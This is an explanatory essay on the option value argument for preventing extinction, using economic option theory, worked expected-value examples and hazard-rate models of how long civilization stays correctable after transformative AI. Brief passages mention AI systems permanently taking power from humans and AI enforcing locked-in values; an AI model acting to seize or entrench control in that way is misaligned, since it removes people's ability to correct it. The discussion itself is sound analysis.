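# How Long Civilization Stays Correctable, and What That Does to the Expected Value of Survival

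## The option value argument and its hidden time limit

The option value argument holds that human extinction is worth preventing because survival lets later people, who know more, decide whether and how civilization should go on. Philosophers disagree about whether the long-run future will contain more good than bad, and about what would count as good. The argument gives a reason to prevent extinction without first settling either dispute, since extinction would leave no one to decide. The strength of that reason depends on how long later people keep the power to act on what they learn.

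### The argument and its premises

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) argued that humanity may not know which outcomes would count as a great success, and may not yet be able to imagine the best ones. He concluded that it therefore makes sense to protect, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognize value and steer toward it. To use this ability well, a later humanity would need far better global coordination and far more technology and resources, which would widen the set of things people can do. It would also need far better knowledge and judgment to foresee what each choice would bring, and values that have not gone bad, so that people want to choose well.

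The philosopher William MacAskill made the point about extinction more directly in 2014. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, quotes him as saying that as long as humanity survives, people "always have the option" of ending it later. MacAskill added that a large cut in population might be the more realistic choice. Because extinction can't be reversed, this difference should matter even to someone who suspects that the future will be bad, since survival lets them postpone the decision.

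Bostrom's version is broader than it may look. It recommends preventing every existential catastrophe, a category that covers extinction but also any permanent and drastic failure of humanity to realize its potential. A bad regime that lasts forever is on the list of things to prevent. Nor did Bostrom describe the present as a safe place to wait. The paper compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which will soon run out of fuel and has to reach space before it does. The time limit drops out of sight when writers narrow the argument to extinction alone, and that narrow version is the one Rozendal takes apart. In paraphrase it runs:

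1. We are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims.
2. Anyone so uncertain should see great option value in keeping, and ideally strengthening, humanity's ability to tell what is valuable and steer by it.
3. So that ability has great option value.
4. Preventing extinction keeps the ability in place.
5. So preventing extinction has great option value.

Rozendal disputes the inference from uncertainty to high option value. An asset normally has high option value when its future usefulness is very uncertain and its loss is irreversible, and civilization seems to meet both conditions. But option value also depends on whether people will later be able to choose using better information, which Rozendal considers the weakest part of the argument. The same assumption is easier to see in the premise that preventing extinction preserves people's ability to steer civilization, since people could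 survive and still be unable to steer it.

MacAskill's sentence contains the word "always". So does the informal restatement in *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on a forum for effective altruists: "if we continue existing, we can always shut everything down later". Nothing in the premises supports that word. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, objects that "later" may be too late. (The post's main complaint is a different one, that the worst futures are the ones whose inhabitants would lack the ability or the will to stop.)

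### Option value in economics

Option value comes from economics, where it applies to decisions such as developing a wild valley or building a factory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates it with Jonny, an ice-cream seller who has fifty cones and earns $1 on each one he sells. A stall by the beach costs $10 for the day. He will sell every cone if the sun shines and none if it rains, and he thinks sun and rain are equally likely.

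The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Reserving the stall has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × (−$10) = $15, and staying at home is worth $0, so he should reserve if he can't learn the weather first. If he could, he would reserve only for a sunny day, and his expected value would rise to 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20. Learning the weather first is therefore worth $5 to him.

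In the book, Jonny can pay for a forecast. Suppose instead that a free forecast arrives in the evening and the stall's owner gives no refunds. If Jonny reserves now, he makes an irreversible choice without the forecast, and that choice is worth $15. Waiting until evening is worth $20, so he gains the same $5 by waiting.

All of that gain comes from the rainy case, because that is the only case where the forecast changes what Jonny does. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that the forecast would be worth nothing to him if he were so lazy that he would never reserve, whatever he heard. Its value also grows with the stakes. If every sum of money were ten times larger, the information would be worth $50. This is why a decision with stakes as large as extinction seems to carry an enormous option value.

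Information is worth even less when it is unreliable. A forecaster who is right 90 percent of the time is worth $2.50 to Jonny, half as much as a perfect one. The value can fall faster with moral questions. In another of the book's examples, the head of a foundation leans toward a malaria charity but has a 1 percent credence that better conditions for laying hens matter a good deal. Knowing for certain whether they do would be worth 27 percent of the budget. If philosophical argument gets such questions right 90 percent of the time, studying the question is worth 18.5 percent of the budget. At 75 percent reliability it is worth 2.9 percent, and at 70 percent it is worth nothing, because no answer would change the grant. The credences are invented, but the pattern is relevant to extinction, where the hope is that later people will have learned something about value.

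The example so far assumes that the stall stays free until evening. Suppose instead that another seller may take it before then, which would leave Jonny at home with $0. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the book. If there is a 90 percent chance that the stall is still free, waiting is worth 0.9 × $20 = $18, which is more than reserving at once. At 75 percent, waiting is worth $15, the same as reserving at once. At 50 percent, waiting is worth $10, and Jonny does better to reserve without knowing the weather, because he may not be able to use the forecast even though it is as accurate as before.

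Economists measure the value of waiting in two main ways, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains how they differ. Both compare taking an irreversible step now with waiting, learning the facts, and then deciding whether to take it.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), Henry (1974) and Hanemann (1989) developed the concept of quasi-option value, which measures what learning adds for someone who will wait anyway. It equals the value of waiting when new information will arrive minus the value of waiting when none will. It can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the information.

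Real option value, from Dixit and Pindyck (1994), is the best result available to someone who can act now or wait and learn, minus the best result available to someone who must act now or never. If this difference is positive, waiting is the better choice.

Both measures give $5 in Jonny's case, where the stall is sure to stay free. They differ in an example from Traeger. A project costs 1 unit and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so starting it today is worth 1 on average after its cost. Waiting reveals the payoff before anyone commits the money, but delay multiplies all later sums by a discount factor β, which is below 1. Waiting is therefore worth β without learning and 1.5β with it. The quasi-option value is the difference, 0.5β. The real option value is 1.5β − 1, or zero if that is negative. At β = 0.9, the two values are 0.45 and 0.35. At β = 0.5, they are 0.25 and zero,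 because someone who waited would still gain from learning but would have done better by starting at once. Waiting to learn and starting at once are equally good when β is two-thirds.

In the argument about survival, extinction corresponds to the irreversible project and survival to waiting. Showing that survivors would learn something useful establishes only that the quasi-option value is positive. To persuade people who expect the future to be bad, the argument must show that the learning is valuable enough to outweigh the harm they expect from survival. Traeger's model also assumes that a decision-maker who waits will certainly be able to act in the second period. That is reasonable for a factory, but for civilization it means assuming that people will still be able to choose the direction of the whole world once they have the information.

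### Correctability and the window

A large option value requires real uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and the ability to choose later with better information. The uncertainty is hard to deny. Extinction is irreversible for humans, but perhaps not for civilization on Earth. Rozendal notes that Earth should stay hospitable to complex life for a few hundred million to a billion years, which may be long enough for another civilization to arise. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the chance of this above 50 percent if humans die out but most other mammals survive. That makes extinction somewhat less bad, but humans would still lose their option.

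Correctability is civilization's ability to choose later. A civilization has it if people who saw that it was heading somewhere bad could still change its direction. The window is the period during which correctability lasts. A fixed future begins when the window closes, and from then on the direction no longer changes, whether it is good or bad.

Lock-in is a related term with a wider use. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) says a feature of the world becomes locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterward. Forethought calls this the best definition it knows, partly because it does not require a state that nobody could leave. It also covers cases where rulers could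 change course but never do.

The definition applies to one feature at a time and allows for degrees, so a lock-in event need not end civilization's ability to correct its course. If one country became permanently dominant, that would settle much about the future, but its people might still be free to change their minds about where to take it. What Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call global value lock-in is a more serious threat to correctability. After it, everyone with power holds values from a much smaller set than seemed possible before, and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside that set.

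The models of the window measure time from the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They start there because AI could remove some of the limits that have kept any one group from controlling the future for long. Forethought describes several ways this could happen. An AI whose goal is to enforce a constitution could do so indefinitely, using stored copies of the original system to check that later versions have not drifted. Rulers who do not age could stay in power forever. People could design their successors, biological or artificial, to share their values. And whoever first claims other star systems might hold them permanently, if such systems are much easier to defend than to conquer.

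These arguments concern what technology would allow, and their supporters do not treat them as settled. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky lists the idea that transformative AI could produce societies stable for billions of years among the weakest parts of his own case for the importance of this century. On the other hand, the decisive moment could come before the technology is complete. Leaders who secure their position for ten years can spend those years securing the next twenty, and then the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". People might then believe for some time that the window was still open when it had, in practice, closed.

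Since nobody knows the date of closing, the models describe it with a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now if it has not happened yet. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used a hazard rate for human extinction of 0.1 percent a year. Bostrom notes that this equals a 9.5 percent risk over a century. The total is slightly below 10 percent because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before.

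The difference matters more at larger rates. Suppose, for illustration, that the window has a 10 percent chance of closing in each year it is still open. The chance that it remains open is 90 percent after one year, 81 percent after two and about 35 percent after ten. Learning can also have a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that people gain the insight they need and act on it. If the window tends to close first, most of the insight will arrive too late to use.

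Jonny loses only his chance when another seller takes the stall, but a civilization that learns too late has to live in whatever future it has fixed. That future can be far worse than no future at all, or far better. So the models have to account for how much of the option's value remains if it expires early, which the original argument left out.

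## What the power to change course is worth, and in which futures

The power to change course is easiest to value if we ignore time. Suppose each possible future either contains people who can and will correct a bad course or doesn't, and this never changes. The power is then worth the losses those people would avoid, averaged over all the futures that might follow survival.

Few writers have estimated what the power to change course is worth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) did so in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, while assessing whether preventing human extinction improves the long-term future. By a future with humanity they mean one in which humans or their successors settle space, since nearly all the beings who might ever live would live in such futures. They estimate the value of one narrow option, which is that later people might learn that settling space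 would do more harm than good and then decline to do it or stop. They leave out people's general ability to learn and adapt because their other estimates of the future's value already include it.

### Four futures in a footnote

Their worked example, in a footnote, uses numbers they say are made up. It combines two uncertainties. The first is which moral view people today would hold after ideal reflection. That view could be downside-focused, so that preventing suffering or other bad things matters much more than creating good things, or balanced, so that creating good things matters too. The second is who will control the future. Good actors have exactly the values that people today would reach after ideal reflection, while indifferent actors have goals unrelated to those values. Each possibility has a probability of one half, so each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter.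 The figures below give the value of settling space if nobody uses the option.

| | Indifferent actors | Good actors |
|---|---|---|
| Downside-focused view is right | −100 | −10 |
| Balanced view is right | −5 | 100 |

Indifferent actors do a great deal of damage on the downside-focused view, because they don't care what suffering their projects cause, but the future they create is close to neutral on the balanced view. Good actors create a splendid future on the balanced view, though even their careful expansion does some harm on the downside-focused view.

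The option to change course affects one cell. Good actors who discovered that the downside-focused view was right would not settle space, so the −10 becomes 0. Indifferent actors would settle it either way.

The footnote doesn't give the averages, but they follow from its numbers. Without the option, the expected value of settling space is (−100 − 10 − 5 + 100) ÷ 4 = −3.75. With the option, it is (−100 + 0 − 5 + 100) ÷ 4 = −1.25. The option therefore adds 2.5.

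That gain is real, but it does not change the decision. If extinction leaves an empty universe worth 0, survival is still the worse prospect at −1.25. In the terms that Traeger uses for investments, the quasi-option value is 2.5 and the real option value is zero: learning helps those who survive, yet not by enough to make someone with these beliefs prefer survival. (Brauner and Grosse-Holz do favor reducing extinction risk overall, for other reasons. One is that some other civilization might settle space if humans died out, and might do it worse.)

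An option that worked in every bad future, whoever was in charge, would change all three negative cells to 0. The average would rise by 28.75 to 25, and survival would be clearly worth choosing. The option in the footnote adds 2.5, just under 9 percent of that increase. This comparison and the variations that follow are calculated from the footnote's numbers and are not published results.

The cell worth −100 accounts for 25 of the 28.75 in missing value, because it has the worst loss and no one in it will act. A 10 percent chance of correcting that future would add 2.5, as much as correcting the mild one for certain.

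The example also shows how little the option helps someone who is close to undecided. If the two moral views remain equally likely, survival without the option has a positive expected value once the chance that good actors will be in control exceeds about 54 percent. With the option, the threshold is about 51 percent. The option therefore changes the verdict only for people whose estimate of that chance lies between the two thresholds.

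### The estimate of 0.07

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also report that, in a separate model, the option was worth 0.07 if the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, all in arbitrary units. The article's text doesn't give the shape of the distribution or the probabilities that later people would decide well, so the figure is hard to check.

The estimate of 0.07 is roughly three-tenths of the value of a perfect option, meaning one that removed every negative outcome. If, for illustration, the value of the future follows a normal distribution centered on zero with that interval, a perfect option would be worth about 0.22. If the value is instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, which gives the same interval, a perfect option would be worth 0.25.

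Later people might have the same three-in-ten chance of using the option in every bad future, or they might have a much better chance in mildly bad futures and almost none in terrible ones. Both patterns can produce 0.07, but they call for different responses. More work on coordination or moral knowledge could help in any bad future under the first pattern, but under the second it would mostly help in the mildly bad ones.

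The article's two sets of numbers imply shares of about 9 percent and about 30 percent. Neither share is evidence about the actual future, because the footnote is only illustrative and the model's inputs are unknown. In both cases the option is well short of perfect, and the article calls its value "probably fairly moderate". An option value of 0.07 could still be decisive for someone whose best guess about the future was exactly neutral, but someone who put the future at −0.3 on the same scale would need a much stronger option.

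### The future as a financial option

Finance has formulas for pricing options, and in January 2019 two people disagreed about whether those formulas apply to civilization. An option is the right, but not the obligation, to trade something at a fixed price. A call is the right to buy, which pays off when the asset's price rises, and a put is the right to sell, which protects its owner when the price falls.

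Marginal Revolution's *The option value of civilization* (2019) is a letter to the economist Tyler Cowen from a mortgage-backed securities trader who signs as CK. CK assumed that the universe has more ways to turn out well than badly, and proposed treating its total moral worth like the payoff of a call option. Options gain value when the underlying asset becomes more volatile, so CK concluded that society should welcome dynamism and risk-taking. CK also claimed that an option's value becomes less sensitive to the current price as volatility rises, a sensitivity traders call delta. By CK's analogy, people who think history could still go almost anywhere should care less about the exact value of the present.

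CK recognized that owning a call would be the wrong analogy if terrible futures were as likely as wonderful ones. Humanity would then be like someone who has also sold a put, and who therefore gains and loses one for one with the asset. CK doubted that this was humanity's position, and thought civilization was far more likely to be wiped out than to have a monstrously evil future.

technicalities (2019), in *[Link] The option value of civilization* shared the letter on a forum for effective altruists, where a commenter named Kit disagreed with most of it. Kit mainly objected that the letter never identifies anyone with a choice, and treats a probability distribution with a long tail of good outcomes as if it were the payoff of an option. A lottery ticket also has a long tail of good outcomes, but its owner has nothing to decide after the draw.

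Kit then suggested that a choice might come from later generations, who may have some control over whether the world continues. Kit called this possibility unclear but worth considering. Such control would work like a put, since people could give up a future whose value had fallen low enough. The put would be incomplete, because control might lie with people who would not use it well, or with nobody. Kit therefore compared the situation to "an X% put on the future", where X is the chance that future altruists control whether the long-term future exists.

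If extinction counts as zero and V is the value of the future when nobody intervenes, a complete put would replace every negative V with 0. An X% put removes only the share X of the loss on average, so a negative V becomes (1 − X)V and a positive V is unchanged. At X = 30%, a future worth −100 would count as −70.

Kit also described the same position as X calls plus a share 1 − X of the future itself. When V is positive, the calls are worth XV and the share is worth (1 − X)V, for a total of V. When V is negative, the calls are worth nothing and the total is (1 − X)V, so the two descriptions agree in both cases.

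It might seem natural to go on and use the pricing formulas of financial markets. Kit explained why they don't apply. Those formulas suit options on things that people can trade. A trader who has sold an option on a share can keep buying and selling the share so that gains on one offset losses on the other, and the cost of doing this determines a fair price. Nobody can buy and sell the long-term future to hedge a position in it. What remains is an ordinary expected value, with a term for what later people will do. Kit offered this admittedly crude version:

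Value of survival = P(good) × how good × P(continue | good) − P(bad) × how bad × P(continue | bad)

P(good) and P(bad) are the probabilities that the world turns out good or bad. The bar means "given that", so the last factor is the chance that later people let the world continue if it is bad. If they always stopped a bad world and never stopped a good one, the second half would be zero and only the good worlds would count.

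One part of CK's letter still holds after this correction. The more power later people have to stop bad outcomes, the more sense it makes to accept a wider spread of outcomes today. Suppose that a policy makes good futures better and bad futures worse, and that the two are equally likely. With an X% put, one extra unit of upside compensates for 1 ÷ (1 − X) extra units of downside. At X = 50 percent, that is two units. At 9 percent, the share from the footnote, it is about 1.1, which leaves almost no reason to accept a wider spread.

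The factor P(continue | good) deserves as much attention as the put, because a power to end bad futures could also end good ones, by mistake or by force. In the footnote's example, a 10 percent chance of wrongly abandoning the future worth 100 would lower expected value by 2.5, exactly what the option adds. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a negative option value very unlikely, because people who declined to settle space for altruistic reasons would hardly do so in just those cases where settling was good. This is a fair defense of the narrow option they define, but a weaker one of a general ability to shut civilization down, which people with other motives might control. Rozendal argues that if a few altruists could end a terrible future, a few ambitious people could end a wonderful one.

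### Ability and motivation

So far X has been a single number, but people's chance of correcting their course surely varies from one future to another. Rozendal sorts futures by whether people have the ability and the motivation to change course. Ability is the power to change civilization's direction significantly, which takes physical means and coordination with others. Motivation is the wish to change direction if the future looks bad. This gives four kinds of future, and only the kind with both ability and motivation has option value.

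The indifferent actors in the footnote lack the motivation to change course, so they could stop but never will, like the rulers in Forethought's account of lock-in. A civilization can also have the motivation but lack the ability. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni on how this might happen. If people begin to settle space before thinking carefully together about their values, the resulting civilizations could be too far apart to coordinate on any moral priority. If AI systems permanently took power from humans, humans would also be unable to change course, however much they wanted to.

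Having both properties is demanding. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list what it would take for later people to decide well against settling space. They would need better values than people have today, or a better understanding of what settlement would be like, and the will to act on moral grounds despite strong economic incentives. They would also need coordination good enough to ensure that not one group set out on its own. Since they would have to clear a threshold on every count, a little progress on each would achieve nothing. Even generous odds shrink quickly under such a rule. Four independent conditions, each with a 70 percent chance, would all hold only 24 percent of the time. (The percentages are illustrative, and the conditions are probably not independent, since a society with better values may also be better at coordinating.)

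Rozendal's grid also shows where bad futures are likely. A society wise enough to recognize a bad course, and powerful and coordinated enough to leave it, would probably not be on one. The futures people fear come from great power without wisdom or without coordination. So the cell where a society can change course is also the cell where the future looks best.

Only a few cases remain in which the option to go extinct would matter. A wise and powerful humanity might have good reason to think the world would be better without it. Or a small group of altruists might be able to end a bad civilization without risking something even worse. They would also have to lack any other way of improving matters much, or extinction would not be their first choice.

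As that last condition shows, the option's value depends heavily on what the option includes. Capable altruists would seldom need to end civilization, because they could usually repair it. The right to shut everything down is therefore nearly worthless to them, but the power to repair may be the reason their future is good. Suppose, again for illustration, that the good actors' future is worth 100 if they keep correcting their mistakes and 50 if they can't. Their power to change course would then add 12.5 to the overall average, on top of the 2.5 from declining to settle space. The low published figures are for the narrow option, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz count the rest elsewhere. Correctability in the wider sense could therefore be worth several times more, even if everyone agreed on the facts.

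But the wider sense does not help where people lack power or don't care. Lukas Gloor worries about this case in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last updated in 2021), written from a downside-focused position. Gloor disputes the argument that even a credence of 1 to 20 percent in the value of creating good futures makes preventing extinction a top priority. Its premise is that survivors who came to hold a downside-focused view could still stay out of space or settle it with extreme care.

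Gloor thinks that leaving the matter to survivors makes people act on a downside-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". If modest and thoughtful altruists end up in control, most of the bad futures have already been avoided. People who fear terrible futures worry that events will unexpectedly pass a point of no return and that compassionate people will never gain control. Hardly any of them are picturing careful philosophers who reach the wrong conclusion.

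Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, approaches the same problem by asking whose lives would be bad. People who control the future can probably end it if their own lives become inescapably miserable, though they might be biased against doing so, for instance by an instinct to survive. So if many future lives are worse than nothing, they probably belong to beings who control very little. Sittler writes that "not everyone enjoys option value", and that those who suffer are less likely than others to enjoy it.

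Factory farming is a present-day example. People killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, most of them from breeds that grow so fast that their bones and legs fail. The birds depend on people to end this, and those people are not the ones it hurts. Sittler adds that selfishness produces suffering on this scale only because factory farming is also an efficient way to make meat and eggs. We don't know whether future technology will make the suffering of powerless beings profitable.

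Worse futures should be easier to correct when the harm falls on the people in charge, because they have more reason to act. When the harm falls on others, a terrible future gives those in power no stronger motive to change course than a mildly bad one.

Sittler draws a conclusion that applies beyond cases with powerless victims. If later people are selfish and gain from the suffering of others, there is little reason to want them to have the choice to end civilization. If they are altruistic, there is good reason to want civilization to continue, but mostly because altruists will make good use of the future, and only slightly because they will have the right to end it.

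These writers agree closely, but they did not reach their views independently. In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from the thesis, Rozendal says that Brauner and Grosse-Holz had already made the arguments, and credits people at the EA Foundation with first teaching the arguments. The forum post also quotes Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Gloor, and DiGiovanni. Their agreement therefore counts as one line of reasoning that several people found convincing. Its central empirical claim is that most of the expected harm lies in futures under indifferent or malicious control. They judge this plausible, but none of them has measured it.

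### Why average openness misleads

Statistics has an exact way to express the scarcity. For each future, let A be the chance that people there can and will correct a bad course. Call this its openness. Let L be the loss they would avoid by doing so, which is zero if the future is good. The expected worth of the option is the average of A × L, and a standard identity splits it in two:

average of (A × L) = (average A) × (average L) + covariance of A and L

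The covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It is zero if openness is unrelated to how bad a future is. It is negative if the worst futures are the least open, and multiplying the two averages then overstates the option's value.

The footnote's four futures show how large the error can be. Good actors are in control in half of them, so average openness is 50 percent. The avoidable losses are 100, 10, 5 and 0, an average of 28.75. Multiplying the two averages gives an option value of about 14.4, but the true value is 2.5 because openness and avoidable loss have a covariance of about −11.9. The same mistake makes the expected value of survival appear to be 10.6 when it is −1.25.

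Asking only about bad futures, as Kit's formula does, brings the estimate closer but still gives it the wrong sign. Three of the four futures are bad, with an average loss of 38.3. Good actors control one of the three, so two-thirds of them continue. The formula then gives survival a value of 25 − 0.75 × 38.3 × 0.67, or about 5.8. The sign is wrong because the formula uses the average loss across bad futures, when the one good actors would stop is mild and the one worth −100 continues.

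The correct X is an average that weights each future by the loss at stake in it. In the example, X is 2.5 ÷ 28.75, or just under 9 percent.

| How openness is averaged | Openness | Implied worth of the option |
|---|---|---|
| Over all futures | 50% | 14.4 |
| Over bad futures | 33% | 9.6 |
| Over bad futures, weighted by loss | 9% | 2.5 |

To calculate what the power to change course is worth, one needs to know both how likely humanity is to keep it and in which futures it would do so. Suppose a survey finds that experts put the chance of keeping it at 50 percent, and they are right. If humanity keeps the power in nearly all the good futures and loses it in nearly all the terrible ones, that figure is a poor guide to how much harm anyone will prevent.

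The sign of the covariance is an empirical question. It is negative in the footnote because Brauner and Grosse-Holz chose numbers to illustrate their view that bad actors cause most of the harm. Different numbers would weaken the effect. If the −10 in the example were −100, so that good actors could do as much damage as indifferent ones, the option would add 25, raising the expected value of survival from −26.25 to −1.25. The option could then prevent nearly half of the avoidable loss. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people who would want to correct a terrible mistake are likely to make one.

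### When more of the value remains

Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that the option to change course is worth more when people's uncertainty about the future is mainly moral. Someone might trust future people but not know whether the downside-focused view is right. Future people could settle that question and act on the answer. Someone else might be sure about values but doubt that future people will be altruistic. In that case, leaving the decision to them has no option value, because future people who lack altruism would ignore the reasons to stop.

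Two invented cases illustrate the contrast. In both, the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, so its expected value is 0. In the first case, the outcome depends on which moral view is correct, and good people are certain to be in charge. They will learn the answer and stop if it is unfavorable, which raises the expected value to 50. In the second, everyone already knows the correct moral view, and the outcome depends on whether those in charge care about it. If they don't care, they won't stop, so the expected value stays at 0. The stakes and odds are the same in both cases, so we couldn't distinguish them by measuring how uncertain the future is.

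In practice people have both doubts, and they also have to ask whose values later decision-makers will share. A commenter on the forum post argues that the option value argument works best for a person whose own options are being kept open. Humanity as a whole is a different agent, and may use its power to change course in ways that this person would find horrifying, such as accepting enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits or punishing outsiders severely. The commenter imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips, but first reflect for a long time on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. That reflection would not reassure anyone who doesn't share their goal.

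Environmental economics has a formal parallel. Di Corato (2011), in *Optimal Conservation Policy Under Imperfect Intergenerational Altruism*, models a society that can cut down a forest only once and is uncertain what the forest will be worth. Each generation has its own government and cares only imperfectly about later generations. As a result, society cuts the forest earlier than it otherwise would, and keeping the choice open is worth less. This holds whether each generation naively expects its successors to share its preferences over time or foresees that they won't. The model concerns patience, not cruelty or indifference, but it shows that an option can lose value just because someone else will decide when to use it, even if the thing it protects hasn't changed.

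Gloor argues that the option still has some value. Some risk of bad outcomes would remain even after long and careful reflection, and people could then reduce it. They would also know more about the world, and might discover considerations that change which risks matter most. For example, they could learn of suffering elsewhere in the universe that only a surviving civilization could prevent. Gloor thinks these harms of omission are less likely than harms humanity would cause itself, but such a discovery would make survival more valuable even on a downside-focused view.

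Gloor's remaining reason is that people's future values may be correlated with how good the future is. If many people conclude, after long reflection, that creating good lives is very important, they may also create many good lives. Someone who is uncertain today should then not simply multiply the present probability of such views by the present estimate of the future's value. That would understate the value of survival, because the future is better than average in the cases where those views win out.

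Gloor concludes that a small credence in the value of creating good futures isn't enough to make preventing extinction a top priority, but that option value becomes highly relevant once the credence is reasonably large. The forum post's practical advice is compatible with this. It recommends some effort to improve the futures that follow survival, and does not recommend increasing the risk of extinction. Another commenter objected that the post's title might suggest that keeping options open is a poor strategy in general. The post criticizes one way of keeping them open, which is to prevent extinction and leave everything else to later people.

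Good intentions don't always make a future mild, and the critics' case is weakest on this point. Gloor describes how well-meaning people could do great harm by building an AI with a definition of suffering that seems right at the time, and giving it lasting control before anyone notices that the definition leaves out beings who matter, such as digital minds as simple as insects. Its makers would want to correct the error as soon as they understood it. In the footnote's terms, this future has good actors and a loss closer to −100 than to −10, so a working option to change course would be worth a great deal. Gloor favors AI systems that remain open to correction because they would give people more time to find such flaws. Whether the makers could still act would depend on how long their control lasted and how quickly they learned.

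## How the chance of correction falls over time

People may be able to correct a future in its first decade but not in its fifth, so its openness has to be described over time rather than by a single number. S(t) is the probability that the window for correction is still open t years after transformative AI arrives. If the window is open at the start, S(0) is 1. As long as a closed window stays closed, S(t) can only stay level or fall.

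### From a closing rate to a curve

If the window can close only once a year, a 10 percent chance of closing leaves it open after a year with probability 90 percent. Two half-yearly chances of 5 percent would leave it open after a year with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 percent. Ever shorter periods bring the figure to 90.48 percent, which is e^(−0.1), where e is about 2.718. A closing rate λ of 0.1 a year has exactly this effect, and after t years

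S(t) = e^(−λt)

If the closing rate changes over time, the chance that the window is still open at time t is S(t) = e^(−H), where H, the cumulative hazard, is the area under the curve of the closing rate up to t. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper on how fast to develop advanced AI, applies the same rule to catastrophe. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. At H = 2, the window still has about a 14 percent chance of being open.

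### Four shapes and the beliefs behind them

With a constant closing rate λ, the window has a half-life of 0.693 ÷ λ, so a rate of 1.39 percent a year gives a half-life of 50 years. A constant rate assumes that threats to correctability keep arriving at the same pace and that society gets neither better nor worse at resisting them. Ord (2023) explains in *The Lindy Effect* that the time left before such an event does not depend on how much time has already passed, as with the decay of a radioactive particle. A window that had stayed open for 200 years would therefore be as likely to close in the next year as a new one.

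If correction has a fixed deadline, S(t) stays at 1 until that date and then drops to 0. One reason to expect a deadline is that a single event might settle everything, such as the allocation of other star systems to permanent owners. Nobody knows the date, so in practice S(t) falls gradually. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first century, S(t) = 1 − t/100. The closing rate then rises the longer correction remains possible, from 1 percent a year at the start to 2 percent at year 50 and 10 percent at year 90.

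The window might also be more likely to close around the AI transition than afterward. Forethought expects AI to bring many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, so an open future could become settled quite suddenly. Later there would be fewer upheavals, because a society that has already made every major invention can't be disrupted by new ones. Forethought uses this stability to explain how rulers might keep control, but it could equally protect a society that had kept its ability to change course, since fewer shocks would threaten its institutions. If the closing rate is λ₁ for the first T years and λ₂ afterward, then S(t) after year T is e^(−λ₁T) × e^(−λ₂(t − T)).

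Finally, the window may have some chance p of never closing. If it otherwise closes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it is still open at time t is S(t) = p + (1 − p)e^(−λt), which levels off at p. Someone could believe this because some institutions might preserve correctability forever, or because permanent control might be impossible, which Karnofsky's doubts about stable societies leave open.

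A falling closing rate gives the window a chance of staying open forever only if the total area under the hazard curve is finite. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states this condition for existential catastrophe, and it applies directly here. For example, if the closing rate starts at 0.5 a year and falls as 0.5 ÷ (1 + t), S(t) drops to 10 percent after 99 years and 1 percent after 9,999 years, and it approaches zero. If the rate starts at the same level but falls as 0.5 ÷ (1 + t)², the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.5, and the window has a 61 percent chance of staying open forever.

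The next table compares four curves that agree at year 50. The parameters are invented for the comparison.

| Shape | Year 10 | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate of 1.39% a year | 87% | 50% | 25% | 0.0001% |
| Deadline at an unknown date in the first century | 90% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3.45% a year for 20 years, then 0.01% | 71% | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 20% chance of never closing, otherwise 1.96% a year | 86% | 50% | 31% | 20% |

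Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the window will still be open after 50 years could therefore hold any of these views. The views differ little over the first few decades, but their estimates for 1,000 years range from zero to almost 50 percent.

### Doubt about the closing rate

Suppose the window for correction closes at a constant but unknown rate, and half-lives of 10 years and 1,000 years seem equally likely. After a century, the window has about a 0.1 percent chance of being open in the first case and a 93 percent chance in the second, for an average of 47 percent.

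Because the person is uncertain about which curve is true, the right estimate of S(100) is the average of the two survival chances. Averaging the closing rates of 6.93 percent and 0.0693 percent a year gives a rate of 3.5 percent and an S(100) of only 3 percent, which is too low. Averaging the half-lives gives 505 years and an S(100) of 87 percent, which is too high.

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in interest rates. A discount factor is what a dollar delivered in year t is worth today. At a constant interest rate r, it equals e^(−rt), the same function as S(t). In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), Weitzman argued that people who don't know the future interest rate should average the discount factors, not the rates. The effective rate then falls over time toward the lowest rate they consider possible, because the discount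 factors for higher rates shrink faster and eventually add very little to the average. Ord notes that the mathematics is identical for unknown hazard rates.

The averaging is easier to justify for the window than for money. Weitzman had to assume that the investment is small compared with the world economy and that its uncertainty is unrelated to how the world turns out. S(t) is a probability, so averaging it over the possible rates follows from the ordinary rules of probability. (Those rules give only the chance that the window is open. If slow closing is more likely in futures that need little correction, the value of the open window still has to take that into account.)

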